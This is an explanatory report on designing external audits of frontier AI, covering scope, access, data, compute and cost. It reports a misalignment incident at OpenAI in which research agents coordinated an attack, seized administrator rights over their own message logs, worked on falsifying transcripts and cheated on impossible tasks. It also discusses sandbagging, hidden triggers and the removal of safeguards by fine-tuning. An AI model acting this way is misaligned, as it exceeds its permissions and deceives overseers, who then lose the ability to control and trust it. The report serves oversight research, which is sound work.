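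| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice; several separate audit teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that experts have never seen |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor relies on the company's word. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 30% on a hacking test, safely below the company's limit. At AAL-1, the auditor would run some of her own tests but mostly accept the company's account of how it got that score. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the release checklist, talk to the people who signed it, and check that the model she tested is the one customers use.

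Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because companies can achieve it now. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. An audit at this level gives outsiders better evidence than a company's self-assessment, but its conclusions go out of date quickly and apply to little beyond the audited system.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They argue that seeking more confidence is worthwhile where people worry more about the risk or where the company has strong incentives to cut corners, and that both conditions plausibly hold for companies competing at the frontier. They do not yet recommend a higher level because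 they consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels combine depth with breadth, which is a drawback because someone might want near-certainty about a single fact, such as whether a company used a certain dataset, without years of access to the whole organisation. Tern's audit of Larch would rank no higher than AAL-1, but its answer to its one question would be fairly solid if Larch handed over the right version. Readers therefore need to know the question and the assumptions behind the answer as well as the grade.

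### Developers' terms and evaluators' terms

The Frontier Model Forum leaves more of the scope to the developer. It describes developers using outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, but if the model is near or past one, the developer might add assessors who use their own methods. Assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a threshold.

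Auditors can save a lot of work by not rerunning tests on which the model scored far below the danger threshold. If a model scored 2% on a test with a threshold of 50%, running the test again would almost never change the decision. But the score may be low because the test understates what the model can do, and the low score then gives the developer a reason not to let anyone check the test.

The Forum's own "methodology review", in which an outsider checks whether a test's design measures the dangerous ability, would help with this. For example, a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and reveal little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The Forum notes that such reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the test, and that they cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test. It would make sense to review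 the design of every important test and repeat only those with results near a threshold.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more control, including the freedom to choose their own measures and to adjust the scope as problems emerge.

Some evaluators have begun to publish their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, conducts every assessment under a set of principles that expands on AEF-1. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a default of publishing as much as possible, and at least enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. It makes exceptions for dangerous details, such as biological datasets and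 techniques for defeating safeguards.

Published terms save negotiating time, since an evaluator can send the same document to every developer. They also make it harder for a developer to ask for special treatment, because the evaluator could agree only by breaking a public promise.

### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's post *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July 2026, lists questions that outsiders should answer after an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed the scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation. Readers can compare this list with the agreed scope to see what the agreement left out.

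The agreed scope had seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

The first six resemble questions on METR's own list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement omitted three topics from the list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

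OpenAI's question was fair, although a company might well hope to hear that the test was to blame. The investigators found that the test had contributed. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. A question from the audited company does little harm if it adds to the auditor's questions rather than replacing one.

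Two of the three investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for datasets, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

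These terms suited questions about what had happened. From the records, METR could conclude that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of that unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. It could also conclude that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to work separately, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts. But transcripts cannot show what the agents would have done in different circumstances, and somebody would have to run the model to find out.

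Because the scope excluded questions about training, METR also could not follow a promising lead. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the incident, so no outsider has answered the excluded questions.

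The audit's date limit also made it harder to check whether the evidence was intact. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. In the following week, agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator rights over the system that stored their messages. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. The agents could therefore have altered the messages before OpenAI copied them, but the transcripts that might have shown this came from outside the agreed period. METR thinks significant tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out. A scope with a date limit should let the auditor look outside those dates to check whether the records are intact.

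The investigation expanded twice without any published trigger. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that joined the conversation but did little hacking. For the third, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the earlier set. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A trigger agreed in advance could have given them a right to the fuller set even if OpenAI had not invited them back.

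OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. METR protected itself by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

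The four companies in METR's earlier pilot had the narrower power to decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

### Reusing earlier findings

An auditor can save a good deal of work by relying on an earlier audit's findings, but some findings stay valid much longer than others. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare three levels of internal audit, and the comparison works just as well for external audits.

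- Findings about a model's abilities and refusals cost the most to produce and go out of date the fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around the safeguards and developers keep changing the models.
- Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and the protection of model weights, last longer and need less specialised expertise.
- Findings about governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, are the cheapest and change the least.

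Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a company might release three models between yearly audits. An auditor could reasonably accept last year's finding about who can stop a release, after checking that the rules haven't changed, and spend her time testing the new model. If she instead did only the cheap governance checks, she could overlook a weak test, as can happen in a compliance audit.

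Reuse is safest when the earlier auditor recorded what her finding depended on. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding specify the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and lapse automatically when these change materially. They concede that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. Until there is one, the two sides should define it in the scope statement. Larch and Tern, for instance, could agree that a new filter or tool counts as a material change but a new colour scheme does not.

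METR (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model could automate research and development. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR updated its review to cover the changes it expected, which was much cheaper than doing a fresh review. METR explained in an appendix how the two versions differed and promised another update if the public text contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

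A later auditor who reuses earlier work also inherits its mistakes. If three audits all rely on the same flawed test from 2026, their agreement proves very little. The later auditor can reduce this risk by repeating a small part of the earlier work and accepting the rest only if the results match. New test requests are preferable for the repeat, in case the developer has seen the old ones.

### Signs of a bad scope

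Companies often have useful suggestions about what an auditor should examine, so who suggested a question matters less to readers than which questions the auditor wanted to ask and couldn't. Readers can easily check this from published lists like METR's, or from a report that identifies who proposed each question and which requests the company refused. If a report on a serious incident covers only questions the company proposed, readers should assume that the company avoided the ones it feared.

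A scope that identifies the audited system only by its brand name is another bad sign, because a company may run many systems under one brand, such as internal research models, special versions for large customers, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. They describe a similar mistake in security, where an auditor finds that the public query service is well protected while the company stores its model weights carelessly. A thief with the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

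The most common abuse may come after the audit, when someone draws a broader conclusion than the tests support. An auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of ordinary queries, that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company's marketing department might then claim that independent experts have confirmed the model is safe. The auditor and the company can prevent some of this by writing down, before testing starts, the strongest conclusion the planned tests could support, and by requiring the company to include the finding's limits whenever it quotes the finding.

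## Matching access, data and compute to the audit question

Once the auditor and developer have agreed on a question, they must decide what access, data and compute the auditor needs to answer it. An auditor who can't see inside a model can sometimes still reach a sound finding by running more queries, which lets the developer keep the model's internals confidential.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot begins to comply with a certain dangerous request, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If she sees only the text, she would need about 10,000 attempts to observe ten cases of compliance. Charnock and colleagues note that she would need far fewer with output probabilities, so the developer can offer either a large query allowance or access to those probabilities.

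Goyal and colleagues propose a way to measure how far this kind of trade can go, and they tried it on three audit tasks.

### How the framework works

1. Choose a target, meaning the fact the auditor wants to establish, such as whether a chatbot's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a metric for how well she establishes it, such as her average error.
3. Train a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can get from the model and guesses the target. This requires examples with known answers, some of which the researchers hold back for testing.
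4. Define the resources. Access starts with the model's outputs, then adds output probabilities or raw scores, then the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages of calculation) one at a time. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.
5. Train and score a probe at every combination of the three.
6. Repeat with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a low score reflects scarce resources and not a clumsy design.
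7. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, as contour lines on a map join points of equal height.

*P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) is the best score achievable with access level *a*, *n* queries and probe size *c*. If *P*(0, 3000, *c*) equals *P*(2, 100, *c*), then 2,900 extra queries make up for two fewer levels of access, and the auditor and developer can trade one for the other. If the score doesn't change with *n*, extra queries can't make up for less access.

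An auditor couldn't do this during an audit, because it requires every level of access and knowledge of the right answers. Researchers would have to do it beforehand on models they control. The scores are also only a minimum, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

### Fairness gaps

If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, its fairness gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) on artificial data, and deliberately gave some much larger gaps than others. Each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which marked the person's group. A probe received between 4 and 100 queries with a classifier's responses, and had to estimate that classifier's gap. It was tested on classifiers that were not in its training set.

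Data and compute mattered most. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. Her main problem is sample size. If she counts approvals among 50 people from each group, and roughly half are approved, her margin of error on the gap is about 20 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, it is about 2 points. A developer that offers her the weights but only 100 queries reveals a valuable secret while doing little to help her measure the gap.

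### Manipulated answers

A developer could cheat in an audit by answering a different query from the one the auditor sent. For example, the auditor submits the details of an applicant whom the model would reject, and the developer instead runs a similar applicant whom the model approves and reports that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. To make the cheating hard to spot, they chose a substitute close to the original input, for which the classifier gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

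The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Probes that received only the predictions stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per classifier and the largest probe. On average, the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input plausibly keeps traces of the real input that later layers have lost. When the probe had some internal access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

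No number of queries could replace access here, at least with this method, because a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. But an appendix to the paper describes a variant with a less careful cheat, in which the substitute was just the nearest input that had the opposite prediction. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases, and the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on how carefully the developer cheats, which the auditor can't know in advance.

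She may also have options the experiment left out. If the model is already on sale, she could send the same queries through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. That would require no internal access, but it would work only if the developer didn't recognise her.

### Lies

The third task used four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to answer whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city," was true. Its hidden instructions were either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe received the user's message and the reply, but not the hidden instructions, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

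The table gives AUROC for the largest probes, averaged over 64 runs.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
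| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, audits using 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored higher (0.92) than those using 3,000 transcripts without hidden-layer access (0.90). The best results (0.98) required both the larger number of transcripts and hidden-layer access. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

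Suppose the probe's ratings of lies and of honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies. She would catch about 57% of lies at an AUROC of 0.90, 63% at 0.92 and 90% at 0.98.

The results vary widely between models, which is not visible in the averages. For Mistral, 2,900 extra transcripts helped more than access to a hidden layer. For Gemma, the two helped about equally, and for Qwen, the transcripts helped far less. An access rule based only on tests of Mistral would be badly wrong for Qwen.

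Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three other types of lie. In one, a model falsely tells a user with harmful intentions that it doesn't know the answer to a question. In another, it deliberately picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In the last, it describes its own character falsely. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the bell-curve assumption, the auditor would catch about 15% of the new lies.

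More access sometimes lowered scores. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. But full access raised Qwen's score on false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87. Extra transcripts also lowered the average score on new lies once the probe had a hidden layer, though not for every model and type of lie.

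A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the hidden instruction to lie, rather than lying itself. This is a serious problem for real audits, where nobody can supply thousands of labelled examples of the lies that matter. Auditors should test a lie detector on types of lie it wasn't trained on before relying on it.

### From the experiments to access rules

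Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and compute together for each type of question. That seems right, and it improves on arguing about access alone, but a regulator shouldn't copy these numbers into a rule.

The finding that compute adds little means only that a bigger lie detector hardly helps. The largest lie-detection probes had about 30,000 parameters per layer of access, which is tiny next to a model with 70 billion. The finding does not apply to the query credits that an auditor needs to test an AI agent on long tasks, because the framework counts queries as data. A developer that cited the paper to justify a smaller query allowance would be misreading it.

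The lie-detection task also makes text-only access look weaker than it is. The text-only probe received a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order. Almost every lie in the training set was a wrong answer to a question of public fact, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could presumably have caught nearly all of them. Internal access is more valuable for lies that nobody can check by looking up the facts, such as a false claim about what the model knows, but the probes did badly on those lies.

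Given the same inputs, logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the neural probes in almost every case.

The equal-quality curves are optimistic too. They show the best of the 64 runs as measured on the test set, but a real auditor wouldn't have the answers needed to pick that run. The difference is usually modest. For Mistral with text only, one setting gave an average of 0.78 and a best run of 0.81. But an auditor with little to work with depends a good deal on luck. With 100 transcripts, one hidden layer and the smallest probe, Qwen's scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 across runs that differed only in the random choices made during training.

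Two of the three tasks used classifiers with three hidden layers and five inputs, so the rates at which one resource substitutes for another probably don't carry over to large models. The reasons behind the results probably do, since estimating an average takes a large sample and an auditor can't tell from a bare "yes" which input produced it.

A better method can sometimes replace access altogether. In some US discrimination cases, a claimant suing over a hiring model must show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory model that performed as well. The obvious way to show this is to train one, but few claimants have the computing power or the data, and developers usually protect the original model as a trade secret. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that bounds the best available trade-off between performance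 and fairness for a model of a given size. A claimant can fit the formula to as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the size of the contested one.

She doesn't need the contested model itself, but she still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data behind it. The formula covers only one measure of fairness and one of performance, and the experiments used only synthetic data, so how well it works on a real hiring model is still unknown.

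### The case for deeper access

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because the results then come from the actual system and match how it would behave in practice. They leave open when an auditor needs more access than that.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more than query access. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule one out. Suppose a model has been trained to misbehave when a message contains a secret sequence of ten letters. There are about 140 trillion such sequences, so a million random queries would cover fewer than one in 100 million of them. Extra data can replace deeper access when an auditor is measuring an average, but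 it is a very poor replacement when she is searching for a rare behavior that someone has hidden.

With white-box access, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or the internal values would change the output. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find dangerous abilities that its safety training has only suppressed. An auditor who can only send queries might conclude that such a model is harmless. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards.

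They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. This often costs the developer less than giving access to the model's internals, and it saves the auditor a lot of work. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can concentrate on the gaps.

Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Researchers developed several of the best attacks on closed models using a freely available model, then tried them on the closed one. So an auditor without internal access can sometimes use a similar open model as a stand-in.

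Two auditing games, in which researchers build models with a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it, give mixed evidence on whether deeper access helps auditors. In a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

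The other game had less encouraging results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors to find out which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities. The auditors could examine the models' internals from the start but classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Probes of the internals helped but raised false alarms about models that were not sandbagging. The scores are only a rough guide because the game had just five models and one team of auditors. The researchers had also built the models to fool the auditors. Still, giving auditors white-box access does not show that a model is free of hidden flaws, and auditors who find nothing should report how likely their methods were to detect a flaw.

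Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access for tests of dangerous capabilities. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are instead levels of confidence in an audit's conclusion.

- AL1 gives her queries, including to helpful-only versions and with the filters off, plus basic information about the model and at least 20 business days. It may suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
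- AL2 adds output probabilities, control over how the model samples its words, fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of the developer's tests. It may suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It may suit a model whose release depends on the result.

They think developers could offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

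They are more cautious about substitution than Goyal and colleagues. They accept that output probabilities or better information can partly make up for a short evaluation, but say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is hidden triggers, which are very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator has the full training dataset. The two positions are compatible, because Goyal and colleagues also found a task on which queries alone achieved nothing.

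Charnock and colleagues tie access levels mainly to how risky the model is. That is a sensible starting point for auditing dangerous abilities, but a poor guide for questions such as fairness, where access to the weights would barely improve the answer even if the model were very dangerous.

Access can also be deep but narrow. In the lie-detection experiment, the probe received only 256 numbers, which the researchers produced by averaging a hidden layer over the reply and compressing the result. A developer could presumably calculate those numbers on its own servers and send them to the auditor without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a broader version, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs her own analyses through an interface. They warn that some internal values would let a recipient reconstruct the weights, so they suggest a process for developers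 to contest particular requests. The auditor also needs a way to check that the numbers she receives come from the right model and input.

### The least access for common questions

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment provides evidence about the entry, "argued" means that a named work gives reasons for it, and "inferred" means that it is based on reasoning alone.

| Audit question | Least access that is plausibly enough | Basis |
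|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Outputs, with a large and representative sample | Tested by Goyal and colleagues on small classifiers |
| How often does the public product give dangerous help? | Outputs with the usual filters on, and enough queries for the claimed rate | Inferred |
| Did the developer answer the query the auditor sent? | Raw scores for a careless cheat, hidden layers for a careful one | Tested by Goyal and colleagues on small classifiers |
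| The same, for a model already on sale | Outputs, checked against an ordinary customer account | Inferred |
| Is the model lying about public facts? | Outputs and a reference source | Inferred |
| Is the model lying about what it knows? | One hidden layer and labelled examples of similar lies; unreliable on new types | Partly tested by Goyal and colleagues |
| What could the model do if it didn't refuse? | Queries to a helpful-only version | Argued by Charnock and colleagues |
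| Could a customer or thief remove the safeguards by further training? | Fine-tuning | Argued by Casper and colleagues |
| Is the model hiding its abilities? | Activations and permission to train the model; still unreliable | Tested by Taylor and colleagues on five models |
| Does the model have a hidden trigger? | White-box access, with no guarantee of finding it | Argued by Charnock and colleagues |
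| Did the developer train on a certain dataset? | Controlled searches of the training data, with no access to the model | Inferred |
| Did the company follow its release procedure? | Dated records and interviews, with no access to the model | Inferred |

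## Estimating, capping and paying for the work

An auditor who knows what access she needs and how many queries she will run can estimate what the audit will cost. She needs the estimate before she agrees to any spending limit, because a limit that would prevent waste in one audit could keep her from reaching an answer in another.

### The cost formula

The cost of testing a model is roughly

cost = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + staff + engineering support + secure facilities

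A token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word. Developers charge for the tokens a model reads and for those it writes, usually at different rates, so the price in the formula is an average.

Short queries cost so little that cost doesn't justify a developer limiting an auditor to a few hundred of them. In the invented audit of Larch, Tern sends 1,000 requests. If each request and its reply together use 2,000 tokens, and the average price is $10 per million tokens, the bill is $20. The 30,000 attempts needed to check a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $600. By comparison, two auditors at $1,500 a day each would cost $45,000 over the 15 working days.

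Agents are far more expensive to test because they work through a task in many steps. Suppose Tern sets Larch's agent 40 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 30 million tokens per attempt. At the same price, an attempt costs $300 and the whole test costs $60,000. The token count and the price are assumptions, but $300 is realistic for hard tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI budgeted the same amount for each attempt in a mathematics test it ran in 2026 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

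Suppose also that three auditors work for 15 days ($67,500), that Larch's engineers spend ten days helping them ($15,000), and that a secure workspace costs $20,000. These three items total $102,500.

| Version of the test | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 5 attempts each, 200 steps per attempt | $60,000 | $162,500 |
| Twice the attempts | $120,000 | $222,500 |
| Twice the steps | $240,000 | $342,500 |
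| Twice the attempts and twice the steps | $480,000 | $582,500 |

Doubling the steps costs more than doubling the attempts because an agent typically rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, the agent reads 300,000 tokens at the 200th step and about 30 million over all 200 steps. Over 400 steps, it reads about 120 million.

Vendors charge less for text that the model has recently read. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of these "cached" tokens at around a tenth of the usual one. The discount makes both versions much cheaper, but the longer one still costs nearly four times as much as the shorter. If the agent summarises its history as it goes, the longer version costs closer to twice as much, but the agent may lose information it needs.

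The other terms in the formula are harder to estimate. In 2024, a group of newspapers suing OpenAI searched its training data for their articles, and neither side had a precedent for budgeting the work. In a joint letter to the judge, the News Plaintiffs (2024) reported that their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on the search and were "nowhere near done". OpenAI replied that it had built a computing environment for the search, installed hundreds of software tools and provided on-call support.

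Some of the fixed costs come from preparing the same evidence for several regulators. *AI Audits*, a memo on state and European audit rules, suggests that a developer keep one file for each family of models, in the format the EU's Code of Practice requires, and attach any extra documents each state wants. That would save mostly staff time, since the developer would still have to run the tests again for each new model.

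### What evaluations have cost

Gundlach and colleagues gathered token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, covering science, mathematics and software engineering. They found two trends that seem to contradict each other:

- The cost of running a benchmark on the best model available rose by 3 to 18 times a year.
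- The cost of reaching any given score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year.

Both can be true because the best models use much more computing to get slightly better results. In an example from the paper, the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, but one more percentage point on the benchmark takes 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

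An auditor should therefore budget separately for new models and old ones. If a test of this year's best model costs $10,000, the same test of next year's best could cost $30,000 to $180,000 on these trends. Next year, testing a model that only matches this year's best might cost $1,000 to $2,000. An audit budget that rises with ordinary inflation would pay for less testing of frontier models every year.

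These ranges are rough. The paper's regressions on frontier models used only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the software data are too sparse to show that the price of a given score fell at all. The benchmarks are also fixed sets of questions, while an audit involves other work.

Individual costs vary enormously. The median price of one run of the science benchmark was eight cents among models that offered the best value at some point, while running the software benchmark on some models cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues also cite about $5,000 for a test of GPT-4 on long documents, and about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles in 2024. The figures for the three benchmarks are for a single run, but Epoch AI ran many models 8 to 16 times, which multiplies the cost by the same factor.

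METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is at the top of the range, with roughly $400,000 of query credits. Gundlach and colleagues warn that even costs of a few thousand dollars put independent testing out of reach of academic groups and shift the work to private firms with enough capital. They ask evaluators to publish what their tests cost. Auditors have a particular reason to do so, because without published costs neither they nor the company being audited can tell whether a proposed budget is reasonable.

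### A cap that changed the result

The clearest evidence on spending limits comes from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures, nearly all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so there was no dispute about which answers were right. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

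The maximum spending per model was therefore 68 × $300, or $20,400. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. It solved five conjectures across all the attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total. The table lists each conjecture by its number in Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős problems.

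| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra never solved any of the last three for less than $300. More attempts under the original cap might have produced a cheaper solution, but nothing in the results suggests this was likely.

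A pricing error makes the effect of the cap clearer. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the testing software calculated costs using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. During this official run, Astra disproved conjecture 1 at an actual cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded that result because it was over budget. The run therefore gives two solutions with a $300 cap and three with a cap of about $550.

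By these figures, the official run must have cost about $36,000 to $38,000. The total that Adamczewski and Bloom report, roughly $20,000, is about what the run would have cost if the cap had worked. The mistake may also have changed how Astra behaved, because the model could check its remaining budget. When it had actually spent $300, the software showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the software had shown that the money was nearly gone.

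Spending eleven times as much produced only two and a half times as many solutions. Much of the extra money went on conjectures that Astra never solved, including 56 on which it completed 172 attempts in total.

Epoch AI doesn't count the extra attempts towards Astra's score, because the budgets, setups and numbers of attempts varied. That is right for comparing models, since each should have the same limits. But the extra attempts are more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, because someone trying to misuse it would not keep to the benchmark's limits.

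A capped result can also go out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Within two months, the August figure of 2 of 68 badly understated what AI could do. Different models and methods may explain much of the increase, so it doesn't show what a larger budget would have achieved in August.

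### Spending limits in tests of dangerous capabilities

If an auditor gives a model $50 per attempt to break into a test network and every attempt fails, the model may be unable to do it, or it may have needed $60. A criminal group that expects to steal $1 million would not stop at $50, so the auditor should base the cap on what a realistic attacker would spend.

A low success rate is not very reassuring either if attempts are cheap. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt costs $300 and 2% succeed, a success costs an average of $15,000, which the same group would gladly pay. The auditor should report this figure next to the percentage, because the percentage alone makes the system seem safer than it is.

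Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a one-in-three chance of completing a task, a test will miss that ability 67% of the time with one attempt, 30% with three and 13% with five. In an earlier mathematics test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in one run and eight over two runs. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked, as a hacker usually can, will keep trying.

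Few auditors can afford to run every task on an attacker's budget. A cheaper option is to run all 40 tasks at $300 each, then rerun eight at random at $3,000 each, for an extra $24,000. If the larger budget makes no difference, the auditor has weak evidence that the $300 cap didn't lower the model's success rate much. The evidence is weak because a model that succeeds on 31% of such tasks at the larger budget would still fail all eight about one time in 20. But if the model succeeds on three of the eight after failing all of them at $300, nobody should rely on the $300 results.

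The auditor should also distinguish attempts that ran out of money from those the model ended without succeeding. In the official Erdős run, all of Astra's unsuccessful attempts used up the budget. Such a result means that the model had not succeeded within the budget, which sets a lower limit on its ability but gives little evidence of the upper limit.

### Kinds of cap

Auditors and developers can limit the work in several ways, and each causes trouble under different conditions.

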